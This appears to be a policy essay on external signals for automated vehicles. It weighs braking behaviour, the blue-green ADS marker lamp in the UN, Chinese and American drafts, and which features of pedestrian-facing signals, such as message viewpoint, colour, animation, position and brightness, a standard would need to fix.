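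A car can make its intention easier to see by braking early, losing most of its speed at the start, and stopping well short of the crossing to leave a visible gap. Subtler movements have worked poorly in studies. Human drivers in a British simulator study drifted towards pedestrians when yielding and away when not. But when Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animations of a car shifting sideways in its lane to signal a stop, the effect was small and few understood the signal. Many thought the car was avoiding them or had made an error. In the special issue, Mohammad and colleagues (2024) tested brief "nudges" of deceleration on drivers deciding whether to overtake and found no effect.

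Moore (2019), in the Stanford dissertation *The design of implicit pedestrian-autonomous vehicle interactions*, suggests that the artificial engine noise electric cars have to make at low speed could also signal that a car is about to yield.

Toyota has worked for years on how vehicle movement communicates. Its Collaborative Safety Research Center contributed to ISO's 2025 guidance and highlights its own research showing that movement can serve as communication and could reduce unnecessary hardware. In an earlier paper, the centre's Josh Domeyer and colleagues accepted that lights deserve research but argued that "behavior is the basis for on-road communication". Domeyer also co-edited the special issue. Toyota has a financial interest in this claim, since carmakers save money if they can leave out a lamp, but the observational studies, which Toyota did not run, also support it.

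A car's passengers and the traffic behind it limit how hard it can brake to show that it is stopping. A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. The table shows this distance for a car travelling at 50 km/h. The last column is based on a driver behind who is travelling at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3 m/s².

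| Braking rate | Distance to stop | Speed lost in the first second | Gap the driver behind needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 48 m | 7 km/h | 7 m |
| 3 m/s² | 32 m | 11 km/h | 21 m |
| 5 m/s² | 19 m | 18 km/h | 34 m |

A driver following two seconds behind has 28 metres, which is enough for the first two rows but not the third. American traffic engineers assume braking of about 3 m/s² when they time yellow lights, so people in cars are used to roughly that rate. Braking at 5 m/s² would be easiest for a pedestrian to see, but it would throw passengers forward and risk a collision from behind. Braking at 2 m/s² is comfortable, but someone looking at the car head-on may hardly notice it slow by 7 km/h.

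A car could do better by varying how hard it brakes. Suppose it starts braking 48 metres from its stopping point, at 3 m/s² for two seconds, and then eases off to about 1.2 m/s². It slows by 22 km/h in those two seconds, against 14 km/h with steady gentle braking, and stops in the same place less than two seconds later than it would with steady braking.

A car that brakes early has to predict sooner whether someone intends to cross, so it will slow for more people who never cross. People interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues already complain about this. One noticed that driverless cars show their brake lights more often than a human driver would, and another that they stop in places where a person wouldn't.

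### Standardise the braking, or leave the signals out

Someone who accepts this argument could still want a standard for how automated vehicles drive, rather than for how they signal. It might set how far from a crossing a vehicle must begin to slow, how far short of the crossing it must stop, and how long it must stay stopped while someone is in front of it. The Stanford car's false start would break such a rule, and so would the Waymos that drove past Geoffrey Fowler at his crossing in San Francisco. A yielding light could not have helped him, because those cars weren't going to yield.

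A rule about how vehicles slow down would be harder to enforce than one about lamps. A laboratory can measure a lamp's colour in an afternoon, while a safe braking distance depends on the slope, the weather and the traffic behind. ISO has also warned that a single way of slowing may suit some regions and confuse others. Pedestrians may also take advantage of cars that reliably stop. One of Nordhoff's interviewees enjoyed stepping off the kerb at the last second to make the cars stop, though this problem applies to any car that reliably yields, with or without a light.

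The simpler policy is to leave out yielding signals. Where lighting rules already forbid them, regulators would not have to change anything. Lee and Domeyer write that the need for eHMIs "remains unclear", and note that ISO's documents leave open whether vehicles need them.

The lack of external signals would matter most when a car has stopped, because a pedestrian then has no braking to read. In this situation, Onkhar's participants relied on the driver's eyes and Waymo turned to its roof display. The argument that movement is enough is strong for a car approaching at speed, but much weaker for a stopped car that may be about to go. If regulators allowed a single exception, a signal that appears only once the car has stopped would be the easiest to defend, because it could not tempt anyone to step in front of a car that was still moving.

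## The case for standardising only a lamp that shows automated driving

In one week of October 2026, GRE (the UN working party on lighting) discussed a draft regulation for the ADS marker lamp, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft standard for it, and NHTSA proposed an American rule. This blue-green exterior lamp gives the mode signal by staying on for as long as the automated system is driving. The lamp looks the same whether a stopped car is yielding, waiting or about to pull away, so it would not help someone in front of the car.

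A signal this narrow is hard to get wrong. A yielding light becomes false if the car then drives on, as it did in the virtual-reality experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues. A marker lamp doesn't indicate what the car will do next, so it stays accurate even if the car has failed to detect a cyclist. In the experiment by Lau and colleagues, nobody crossed unsafely in front of a car that showed only its automated status.

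People would struggle to learn what the lamp means from experience, though. They can learn a yielding signal by watching whether the car then yields, but nothing a car does afterwards reveals whether a computer was driving, particularly at level 3, where a person sits behind the wheel either way. Governments and carmakers would have to tell people what the lamp means, and that only works if it means the same thing on every car.

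### Police, ambulances and public opinion

Japan's National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory gave the official reasons for the lamp in UNECE's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a paper for the UN task force writing the regulation. It argued that the lamp would help police manage traffic and enforce the law, help emergency vehicles get through, and make automated vehicles more acceptable to the public.

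The police have the clearest use for such a lamp. Some countries let a level 3 driver look away from the road while the system drives. An officer who sees a driver watching a film there cannot tell whether the driver is breaking the law, because a level 2 car looks the same from outside. The officer could tell at a glance if the car had a lit lamp. Mercedes-Benz gave this as one purpose of its turquoise lamps when it announced American approvals for them in December 2023.

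Several features of the drafts are meant to help enforcement. If drivers could switch the lamp on by hand, those who wanted to text at the wheel would use it to avoid being caught, and a lamp on a level 2 car would let its driver do the same. Drivers might still fit fake lamps, which rules for new vehicles cannot prevent.

A firefighter waving traffic past a crash needs to know whether anyone in an approaching vehicle will act on a hand signal, and an ambulance driver needs to know whether the car ahead will pull over as a person would. The lamp would show emergency crews that a computer is driving, but they would have to learn separately how each maker's system behaves.

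Public acceptance is the vaguest of the reasons, and the evidence could support or weaken it. Many people don't notice when a car has no driver, so a lamp would mostly inform people who were crossing without trouble. Some of them might feel reassured, but others might take more risks, since pedestrians in the German study that Lee and Domeyer report set off sooner in front of an apparently driverless car.

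### The objections

OICA, the international association of carmakers, set out its concerns in a paper to GRE in April 2026. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, OICA wrote that the industry does not seek a mandatory lamp and that nobody has demonstrated a net safety benefit in real traffic. It also warned of attacks on marked vehicles, cargo robbery, risks to children, new openings for hackers, and fake or misused lamps.

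Some of these risks barely depend on the lamp, since anyone who wants to attack a robotaxi can already recognise one by its sensors. The lamp would add more risk to vehicles that otherwise look ordinary. On a lorry on a motorway at night, for example, a blue-green light could show thieves that the cab may be empty. OICA's members would also have to pay for the lamps. OICA has still taken part in the work, and in October 2026 it argued for extending the regulation to trailers.

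Other drivers might exploit the lamp. An automated car keeps its distance and brakes when someone pulls in front of it, so a driver who can identify one can cut in with little fear of a collision. A Chinese standards institute made this complaint about blue lights on level 2 cars in July 2026. Pedestrians could also take advantage of cars that reliably stop, as one of Nordhoff's interviewees already did. Nobody has measured how much a lamp increases this behaviour on the road. The effect is probably smallest for robotaxis, which local people know by sight, and largest for level 3 cars.

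Glare is easier to fix. Zhu Xichan, a professor of automotive engineering at Tongji University, has criticised the blue light on Chinese cars for dazzling people and asked for the standard to specify a more suitable colour. Regulators can fix the rest of the problem by limiting brightness at night.

The hardest objection to answer is that the lamp doesn't show pedestrians what they most want to know. At the September 2026 meeting where the UN task force discussed the marker lamp, South Korea's vehicle-testing institute, KATRI, presented a five-year project on signals that give pedestrians more information. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, messages projected onto the road cut the time people took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds. Cyan text did better than symbols. The share of people who trusted automated vehicles rose from 24.0% to 41.5%, and the share who thought them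 safe rose from 21.6% to 37.3%.

These gains are large, but KATRI also reported that every group of participants crossed 100% of the time when the vehicle showed a yielding message. A signal that everybody obeys is dangerous when it is wrong. Supporters of the marker lamp can reasonably prefer a signal that gives nobody a cue to cross, but they have to justify it by its value to the police and emergency services, because pedestrians gain little from it.

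### From SAE to Mercedes-Benz

The lamp began with J3134, a voluntary American document that SAE International published in 2019. It specified blue-green because other vehicle lamps hardly use that colour. SAE (2025) told GRE that it was carrying out its regular five-year review of the document. By then regulators were already borrowing from J3134, and the draft UN regulation takes the lamp's colour from it.

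Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to win permission to use such lamps in the United States. They were for its Drive Pilot system, which drives at level 3 in slow motorway traffic. In December 2023 the company announced that California had approved the lamps on test cars for two years and Nevada had approved them on production cars from the 2026 model year. It put them in the headlights, tail lights and door mirrors so that people could see them from every side.

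An approval from one state does not apply in another, so state approvals were a poor way to give a lamp a common meaning. NHTSA's proposal would replace them with a federal rule. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), a manufacturer that chose to use the lamps would install four to eight steady-burning ones at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground. They could light only when nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road, which excludes level 2 systems.

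### The UN draft

GRE's task force on autonomous vehicle signalling requirements (TF AVSR) has worked on the same problem for years. In October 2023, experts from Germany and OICA showed GRE a test car with turquoise lamps that followed both J3134 and a Chinese draft (UNECE, *AVSR task force demonstration of ADS marker lamps*, 2023). The task force then began planning a switch to turn the lamps off in countries that do not allow them, according to the next GRE agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

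The first draft specifications followed a year later, in GTB's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp (ADS ML)* (2024). GTB is an international body of vehicle-lighting experts that has supplied much of the technical text. In October 2025 Japan urged GRE to finish the lamp regulation by mid-2026, when the UN's general rules for automated driving were due. The UN adopted the general rules on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The lamp regulation missed the mid-2026 date, so countries will be able to approve automated vehicles under common UN rules before they have a common lamp.

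GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (June 2026) sets out specifications for cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles (UN categories M, N, L6 and L7). Each vehicle would need blue-green lamps at the front and rear, at least 250 mm above the ground, and might also need them on the sides, depending on its length. The lamps would come on automatically, only when the automated driving system was doing all the driving, and nobody could switch them by hand.

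The June specifications set these limits on brightness, in candela, the unit for how strongly a lamp shines in a given direction:

| Lamp | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 50 to 300 candela | 10 to 125 candela |
| Rear | 20 to 120 candela | 4 to 42 candela |

The night-time ceilings are less than half the daytime ones, which limits glare. UN rules require at least 400 candela from a daytime running lamp, so even the brightest permitted marker lamp would be dimmer than the white lamps beside it and would have to stand out by colour. The task force has discussed letting the marker lamp replace daytime running lamps and front position lamps, but a marker lamp within the June limits would be too dim to meet the current minimum for a daytime running lamp.

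The newer working draft of September 2026, again from GTB, adds trailers. A lorry's trailer hides the rear lamps of the vehicle pulling it, so drivers behind would otherwise see nothing. The draft has separate day and night levels for front, rear and side lamps, but leaves several questions open, including:

- how a vehicle decides that it is day or night
- whether lamps on the roof could be an alternative
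- whether a marker lamp can share a unit with a turn signal

Japan has proposed resolving the last of these by switching off the marker lamp on the side where the turn signal is flashing. In July, the task force also asked governments, in UNECE's *AV signalling* (2026), whether tractors should be included and whether the lamp should mean anything on a parked vehicle.

Another open question is whether the lamp may pulse. The task force raised it with GRE in UNECE's status report *TF AVSR*. Japan wants a steady light that changes only by dimming at night. Besides being simpler, a steady light would be easier to tell apart from intent signals, which often use pulsing strips. If marker lamps pulsed too, pedestrians could mistake a light that means "a computer is driving" for one that means "I am stopping".

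The task force presented a first draft of the regulation at GRE's session of 20 to 23 October 2026, but GRE did not adopt it. Japan wanted GRE to finish it without delay. The European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise and suggested consulting WP.1, the UN forum responsible for the road traffic conventions. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the chair asked the task force to continue and to prepare an official document for the next session. GRE has recently met every April and October, and proposals it approved in April 2026 went to WP.29 that June and November. On that timetable, WP.29 could vote on the lamp in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, provided turquoise is accepted.

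### Mandatory or optional

The UN texts have shifted on whether a vehicle must have the lamp. GTB's June specifications made front and rear lamps mandatory. The September draft set requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps, and included a tentative note that countries may prohibit their use. The task force's chair wanted a similar footnote and proposed, in UNECE's *ADS marker lamps*, that the lamps stay off in countries that do not allow them, even while the system is driving.

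The latest proposals on GlobalAutoRegs combine these positions. They again make front and rear lamps mandatory, with side lamps optional except on minibuses and medium-sized lorries. But the lamps would light automatically only in countries that require them, and would stay off in countries that prohibit them. This seems to mean that the regulation would define a complete set of lamps, while each country would decide whether vehicles on its roads have to use one. A car's lamps could therefore turn off when it crosses a border, even though its system is still driving.

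The American proposal would let manufacturers choose whether to fit the lamps. Potter notes in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a driverless car without them would be just as legal.

An optional lamp is less useful to the police than a compulsory one, because an unlit car might still be driving itself. This matters more as level 3 cars become more common. Suppose officers see 1,000 drivers using their phones in a country that permits it at level 3. If 20 of those cars are driving themselves and half of the 20 have lamps, then 10 of the 990 unlit cars are also driving themselves, and an officer who stops an unlit car is wrong about 1% of the time. If 500 of the cars are driving themselves and half of those have lamps, the officer is wrong in 250 of 750 stops, or a third.

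An optional lamp would therefore work tolerably well for police at first, but less well as automated driving spread. A regulator could start with an optional lamp and require it later, but cars sold without lamps in the meantime would stay on the road for many years.

### China's little blue lights

In China, carmakers adopted the lamp before regulators had fixed its meaning. Regulators had drafted the right rule in 2021. According to Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026), that draft standard reserved the lamp for vehicles at level 3 and above and specified its colour and light distribution, but the final version, GB 5920-2024, left those clauses out.

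Carmakers then fitted blue lights anyway, mostly to cars with advanced level 2 systems. Chinese drivers called them "little blue lights". The lights differed in colour, brightness and position, and the technology blogger 好机友 wrote in *电车的小蓝灯，正式进国标了* (2026) that they looked more like "marketing hardware". No rule set out when they should turn on or off.

By Rosch's measure, the blue light had very low cue validity in China as a sign of automated driving. Level 3 cars were not yet on sale there at any scale, so a human was responsible for driving almost every car with a blue light. Anyone who took the light to mean that a computer was driving would have been wrong nearly every time. A pedestrian who had correctly learned the lamp's meaning from an article about J3134 could have been worse informed on a Chinese street than someone who had never heard of it.

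From 27 July 2026, the Chinese authorities barred the lights on newly certified passenger cars. According to TechNode's *China reportedly moves to bar blue ADAS lights* (2026), testing agencies reject any new model submitted with the lights, starting with the ministry's 410th batch of applications. The bar did not affect cars already on the road, and the authorities were still studying what to do about them. A lighting supplier told Gasgoo that the change would cost carmakers little. LED manufacturers that had developed special components for the lights faced bearable losses.

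At the end of July the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute said that at night the lights dazzled other road users and made it harder for nearby drivers to judge the traffic (Qiu 2026, *汽车自动驾驶系统标志灯将有统一标尺*, Shanghai Securities News). It said other drivers also used the lights to pick out cars they could cut in front of or follow closely. Qiu's account of the explanation contains no crash figures, so the size of either problem is unclear.

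On 20 October the ministry published a draft revision of GB 4785, the mandatory national standard for exterior lamps. The state news agency Xinhua's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026) summarises the rules for marker lamps. Only vehicles with a level 3 or higher system may have them. All the lamps must light together automatically when the system takes over, stay lit while it is active, and go off together when it exits. They must stay off while the car is using level 2 functions. The lamps must be blue-green, and drivers may not switch them by hand. They remain optional, as Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) notes.

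| | UN draft regulation | Chinese draft standard | American proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a vehicle have the lamp? | Each country decides | No: optional at level 3 and above, forbidden below | No |
| Colour | Blue-green, with reservations from the European Commission and the Netherlands | Blue-green | Cyan |
| When the lamp lights | Automatically while the system is driving, but only in countries that require the lamp | Automatically while a level 3 or higher system is driving | Only when nobody in the vehicle has to watch the road |
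| Next step | Official document for GRE's next session | Comments until 19 December 2026; proposed start on 1 January 2028 | 30 days of comments after formal publication |

The Chinese draft would also ban exterior lamps that display text, except for light-up logos, and lamps that form faces or other human-like figures with expressions. These rules would exclude a lamp that spells out "I SEE YOU", as well as the smiling face that Nottingham researchers put on their car. Yet text did best in KATRI's tests, and Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon's scoring favoured it when combined with careful movement. If the ministry adopts the draft unchanged, China will have chosen a mode signal and ruled out one of the most promising ways to show intent.

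Hu Chuan, an associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Qiu that what matters about the blue light is whether it has a clear and necessary meaning in traffic. Wang Ning of Tongji University concluded more broadly that functions affecting order on public roads need common rules before carmakers introduce them widely.

That lesson is fair but incomplete, because China did have a rule. GB 4785 already limited exterior lamps to white, red and amber, so the blue lights broke it from the start. Carmakers fitted them anyway, and the authorities did not begin rejecting new models until July 2026. A standard that reserves blue-green for level 3 will need stricter enforcement than the colour limits received. Carmakers will also be more tempted to break it, because a lamp that marks a car as truly self-driving is more useful for marketing than a decorative one.

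Dropping the level 2 lights would not resolve the institute's complaint about cutting in either. Other drivers could also cut in front of cars showing a lamp reserved for automated driving, and that lamp would more reliably indicate which cars will brake for them. In its draft, the ministry accepts that risk so that the lamp has a definite meaning.

The blue lights already on the road may cause trouble for longer. If the standard takes effect in 2028, new level 3 cars will show blue-green lamps among older level 2 cars showing blue ones, and people will have to tell the two shades apart at a distance to know whether a human is driving. A software update could probably switch off many of the older lights, but only if the authorities require one.

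## The case for a common minimum: which features of a signal a standard must fix

A standard could require much more than a marker lamp without dictating the whole design. Tran and colleagues argue that regulators should fix a few "universal parameters", such as permitted colours, brightness, flashing patterns, mounting positions and the conditions that switch a signal on. Manufacturers and local authorities could then add "contextual extensions", for example in a shared space without kerbs or for people with impaired sight. Their model is the turn signal. Rules control its colour, flash rate and visibility, but cars can use a plain bulb, an LED strip or a strip that lights up in a sweep.

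Tran and colleagues came to this view after analysing 620 publications from 2014 to 2025, 55 of them reviews or taxonomies. They also looked for external signals at 47 companies and collected the relevant regulations. Researchers had tried many kinds of signal. Lights featured in 163 publications, displays in 153, eyes, faces and other human features in 47, sound in 44, projections in 37, and moving parts such as mechanical arms in seven. Concept cars were just as varied. Audi proposed a laser that would spell out "Stop!" in front of pedestrians, and Jaguar gave a vehicle virtual eyes. The vehicles that went into service mostly have light domes, light bars and simple sounds, and regulations cover little besides lamps and colours.

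Tran and colleagues call this narrowing a funnel and regard it as convergence. But a light strip may have survived because it is cheap, sturdy and close to what lamp rules already allow, rather than because people understand it best. Text has done well in experiments, yet China's draft standard would ban it. The research also thins out where a standard would need it most:

| Feature of the signal | Publications that examine it |
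|---|---|
| Message, including its viewpoint | 89 |
| Channel (sound, or several channels together) | 50 |
| Light patterns | 25 |
| Colour | 16 |
| Position on the vehicle | 15 |
| Ability to address one particular road user | 13 |
| Timing | 12 |
| Legibility at a distance | 6 |

Researchers also cannot simply pool these results. Tran and colleagues gave up on a combined statistical analysis because studies used the same name for different measures and often left out effect sizes.

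### Which situations need a signal

A vehicle could signal that it is driving itself, giving way, waiting, moving off, or refusing to give way, or that it has noticed someone. People would have to learn each signal, so a minimum should leave out any they can do without.

The signal for refusing to yield looks like one of these. Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2021), in *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?*, showed short videos to 1,434 people recruited online. In each video a car with no one inside approached at 50 km/h, seen from the kerb, and viewers held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. There were 276 versions, of which each person saw about 40. When the car was going to stop, text or a green or cyan light made people feel safer than a blank display did. When it was not going to stop, the red messages "DON'T WALK" and "WON'T STOP" and a plain red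 bar all worked about equally well, but only slightly better than no message, presumably because people could see the car coming.

If a standard leaves out the refusal signal, it has to define what a blank display means. One maker might leave the display blank when the car will not stop, and another when the car has not yet decided whether to stop. The only safe rule for pedestrians is to treat a blank display as "do not assume this car will stop", and governments would have to teach that rule along with the signal.

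The case for a signal that the car has detected a pedestrian is harder to judge. The reviews that Tran and colleagues compare often rank signalling the car's intention above signalling its awareness of the pedestrian. A car can detect a pedestrian and still have the right of way, so a pedestrian who takes "I see you" to mean "I will stop" makes an understandable but dangerous mistake.

### Whose viewpoint the message takes

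Experiments mostly favour messages that address the pedestrian ("walk"), while expert reviews prefer messages about the vehicle ("stopping").

Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of message perspective*, compared messages written from different perspectives in a test on engineering students in Delft. They showed photographs of a car with one of six texts on its bumper. WALK and DON'T WALK addressed the pedestrian, BRAKING and DRIVING described the car, and GO and STOP could be read either way. Participants read the statement "I can cross", saw the photograph, and pressed yes or no as fast as they could. They saw each text three times, once with no digits to remember, once with two and once with five, because real pedestrians also have other things in mind. The researchers tested 165 students and excluded 62 who had repeatedly answered too early or too late, which left 103.

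The researchers measured clarity by asking participants to rate each text from 0 to 10 at the end and by calculating how far participants agreed on the answer. The agreement score is 2 × |*Y* − 50%|, where *Y* is the percentage who pressed yes. It is 100% if everyone gives the same answer, 80% if they split 90 to 10, and 0% if they split evenly.

| Text | Viewpoint | Mean clarity rating |
|---|---|---|
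| DON'T WALK | Pedestrian | 9.05 |
| WALK | Pedestrian | 8.74 |
| DRIVING | Vehicle | 7.60 |
| BRAKING | Vehicle | 7.19 |
| GO | Either | 6.66 |
| STOP | Either | 5.75 |

WALK and DON'T WALK also had the highest agreement scores and, when there were no digits to remember, the fastest answers. BRAKING and STOP had the lowest scores and the slowest answers. When people had to remember digits, they made nearly the same decisions but answered faster, perhaps because they wanted to type the digits before forgetting them. Most people took GO as permission for themselves and STOP as an order to themselves. Eisma and colleagues attribute this to egocentric bias, the tendency to judge from one's own position because taking someone else's requires effort.

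Part of the gap may come from the wording. A car can brake for many reasons, so a pedestrian who reads BRAKING cannot be sure it will stop for them. Bazilinskyy and colleagues also included WILL STOP, a fairer comparison with WALK, in their videos. People still felt safer crossing in front of a yielding car with WALK than with WILL STOP, and safer with WILL STOP than with a light bar. In an earlier experiment, *Survey on eHMI concepts*, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019) compared "Walk" with "Will stop" in several colours, and green "Walk" persuaded the most people that they could cross.

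The reviewers' objection concerns the other vehicles on the street. WILL STOP is true if the car displaying it stops, but WALK is good advice only if every vehicle in the pedestrian's path stops. Suppose that on one in ten occasions when a car gives way, a vehicle in the next lane does not. A car displaying WALK then gives bad advice one time in ten, even if its own systems work perfectly. Eisma and colleagues accept the problem and write that WALK should perhaps not appear on cars at all. They suggest SAFE TO CROSS for cases where the car's sensors confirm that the road is clear, but the sensors may not be able to detect every vehicle, such as one hidden behind a bus.

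Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested what happens when two lanes of cars give different signals. Forty-five people aged 20 to 28 crossed a street in virtual reality while a headset tracked their eyes. Automated cars came along both lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart, and only the cars in one lane gave way. Each lane's cars had no display, a vehicle-centred text such as "Braking", or a pedestrian-centred text such as "Walk".

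Vehicle-centred texts took more attention. People looked longer at the display on the nearer car, and their gaze strayed more to cars in the other lane. Pedestrian-centred texts led to more misjudgements when cars in only one lane yielded, mainly when a yielding car in the far lane drew attention away from cars in the near lane that were not stopping. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent less time looking at the relevant cars and waiting than people normally did without a misleading signal. This criterion measures carelessness rather than collisions, and the cars were slow. But the effect was in the direction the reviewers predicted, and it appeared in the situation that single-car experiments leave out.

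Liability is another argument against instructions. If a car displays WALK and a car in the next lane hits a pedestrian who obeys, the maker of the first car will have to explain why it gave that advice. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter describe a dilemma in which the texts people find clearest also raise problems of liability, legibility and technical feasibility.

The experiments and the reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they use different criteria. In the Delft experiment, "clarity" means that people answer quickly and agree with one another. With WALK they agree on crossing, which is dangerous when a second car is coming. The vehicle-centred message is therefore safer on a street with several lanes, even though people take longer to read it. The experiments are still useful for wording that message. It should describe the outcome ("will stop") instead of the process ("braking")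 and avoid GO and STOP altogether, as Eisma and colleagues recommend.

A standard must fix whether a signal describes the car's action or the pedestrian's, even if it uses lights instead of words. Eisma and colleagues mention a survey by Fridman and others in which most people thought that a car displaying a red STOP was stopping for them, perhaps because the red reminded them of a brake light. Zhang, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin gave a car a steady green strip for waiting and a fast-moving red strip for driving, so that pedestrians would read the colours like a traffic light. According to the 2019 survey, people read them the opposite way, taking green to mean that the car was going. If a standard leaves the viewpoint open, two cars at one crossing could show the same green light, one to mean "you go" and the other "I go".

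### Light, text, symbol, projection or sound

In the first part of their 2019 work, Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter asked people online to judge the clarity of 22 concepts from industry, using the companies' own images, videos and patent drawings. People generally found text the clearest. A zebra crossing projected onto the road also did well, while lights seemed relatively unclear, and a considerable share mistook a wordless display for a sensor. The comparison is rough, since a polished video has an advantage over a patent drawing, but text also did better than a light bar when the car was giving way in the 2021 experiment, which controlled for this.

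People have to look straight at text to read it, young children cannot read it, and it has to be large. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon assessed a bumper display with letters 3 inches (7.6 cm) high. At 50 metres, such a letter covers about 5.2 minutes of arc, only slightly more than the 5 that someone with 20/20 eyesight needs to read it. Many people would therefore have to wait until the car was closer, and those with poor sight would have to wait longer still.

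How well people can see a projection depends on the road surface and the light. An earlier experiment by Eisma and colleagues found that people were less inclined to cross when the message was on the road than on the roof, windscreen or bumper. The zebra crossing that did so well in the survey is also an instruction, so it has all the same drawbacks as WALK.

Sound is the only one of these forms that works for blind people. The reviews in Tran and colleagues warn that noise drowns it out and that many cars sounding at once would be confusing. People had similar doubts about audible signals at pedestrian crossings in the twentieth century, when even large American organisations of blind people disagreed about whether the signals were needed. The debate eventually moved on to which crossings should have them and what they should sound like. If the minimum included only lights, blind pedestrians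 would be no better off than they are now.

Lights need a standard more than text does. A person who can read English needs no training to understand "will stop", whichever company wrote it. People have to learn what a light strip means, and Tran and colleagues report that reviewers consider standards particularly urgent for lights. A regulator could reasonably specify the light in detail and set only limits on text, such as letter height and forbidden words. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a light bar that people notice from far away and text that they read as the car comes closer.

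### Colour

Most of the colours that people can easily tell apart already have a meaning in traffic. Red means stop on a traffic light and braking on the back of a car. Amber means turning or a hazard, and green means go. In much of the world, flashing blue lights are used by the police and ambulances. White is the colour of headlights, so a white signal near them is harder to see beside the much brighter lamps. Red and white also show drivers at night which way a vehicle is facing, so a red lamp on the front would confuse them.

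This leaves blue-green, or cyan, which SAE and the regulators drafting marker lamp rules have chosen. The early experiments supported it. As Bazilinskyy and colleagues recount, Werner compared colours and preferred cyan because it is distinctive, attractive and visible at the edge of vision. Faas and Baumann drove a car with a hidden driver past people, who rated a cyan light above a white one for how well it stood out, how well it suited its purpose and how safe it made them feel. In an online survey by Dey and others, people regarded cyan as neutral, though some thought it was close enough to green that it could be taken to mean "you may cross".

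In the 2021 experiment, viewers felt as safe crossing in front of a car with a cyan signal as with a green one. Both colours, shown as a plain bar with no text, made them feel safer than an unlit display did, while red made them feel less safe. Bazilinskyy and colleagues therefore advise caution with cyan, particularly for a signal that means "do not cross".

The result depends partly on the shade. They used aquamarine, which is at about 161° on the usual colour wheel, where green is at 120° and pure cyan at 180°. Dey's survey used pure cyan. People in the 2021 experiment also watched on their own screens, so the researchers could not control the exact colour each person saw. A bluer shade might remove the confusion with green, but it would be closer to police blue. The usable range is narrow, and names like "turquoise" and "cyan" cover too many shades, so a standard has to define the range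 by measurement, as SAE already does for other signal colours.

The confusion also matters for the marker lamp, which stays lit whether or not the car is going to stop. If people read it as a green light, it would encourage them to cross at the wrong moment. The small test by Lau and colleagues showed no such effect. The bar in the 2021 videos lit up as the car approached, which looks like a message, whereas a marker lamp would already be on. The danger is therefore unproven, but regulators should test their chosen shade on moving cars before making it law.

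If a standard does not fix colour, mode and intent signals will end up sharing one. Six of the 22 company concepts in the 2019 survey used a shade of turquoise or cyan. Once regulators reserve blue-green to show that a computer is driving, a maker that also uses it to show that the vehicle is giving way makes both signals less reliable. Intent signals would need another colour, most likely white, although white stood out less in Faas and Baumann's test. Signals should not rely on colour alone, because people with the most common kinds of colour blindness have trouble telling red, green, brown and orange apart.

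### Animation

A light strip can be steady, pulse, sweep, grow or shrink. Lagström and Malmsten Lundgren tested a strip that expanded when the car was giving way and contracted when it was about to move off, and found that people needed a short period of training. The experiments give no evidence that any movement of light has an obvious meaning. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon accidentally reverse the meaning of their own signal. They describe a light bar that stays steady while the car drives and sweeps when it is going to stop, and later in the same paper they describe the opposite.

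Agreement matters more for the pattern than for any other feature, because any pattern will do if everyone learns it. A standard would have to tie one pattern to one meaning and forbid its use for anything else. It would also have to limit the flash rate, because lights that flash more than three times a second can trigger seizures in some people. Finally, it would need to set a minimum difference from the rhythm of a turn signal, which flashes once or twice a second.

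### Position and viewing angle

In the 2021 experiment, displays on the bumper and roof worked better than one on the windscreen, probably because the sloping glass tilted the display away from the viewer. But the road in the videos was otherwise empty. In a line of traffic, the car in front hides the next car's bumper, so a signal on the roof is easier to see.

Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon simulated a sport utility vehicle on a computer to find which parts of it people can see in eleven situations, such as standing on the pavement, driving towards it, or waiting as it leaves an alley. They counted a part as visible if some point on it appeared at least half as often as the most visible point on the vehicle. By this measure, the front wings were visible in seven situations, the headlights and bonnet in six, the bumper in five, the windscreen in two and the flat roof in one. A dome that stands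 up from the roof, like Waymo's, would be easier to see than a flat roof.

No single position on a vehicle works for everyone who needs to see the signal, so a standard should set the directions from which it must be visible and let the maker choose where to put it. Lamp rules already work this way, which lets the same rules cover a bus and a small delivery van. Without that requirement, a maker could put the display where it looks best from the front but where someone stepping out beside the car cannot see it.

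### Brightness

Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that people in virtual reality and on real roads tended to overlook eHMIs unless the displays were very bright. Displays that bright would dazzle people at night, which was a complaint about China's blue lights. Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon's questionnaire covers light levels from 0.0001 lux on an overcast, moonless night to 130,000 lux in full sun. A signal therefore needs at least one brightness level for day and one for night, as in the UN's marker lamp drafts.

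There is hardly any evidence on which to base numerical requirements for intent signals. For the designs they assessed, Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon found no adequate data on how well people read them in different light, rain or fog, or from different distances and angles. Most experiments have taken place in clear weather, in virtual reality or on a screen. Some researchers borrow letter sizes from ISO's standard for electronic displays, which is meant for people sitting at a screen, not for someone 40 metres away on a wet street. Laboratories could fill this gap cheaply, and if they do not, manufacturers will set the brightness by eye.

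### Timing and distance

A yielding signal can come on when the car decides to stop, when it starts braking, or when it has stopped. In virtual-reality tests, the benefit was largest when the signal came on before braking, but at that point the pedestrian has no way to check it.

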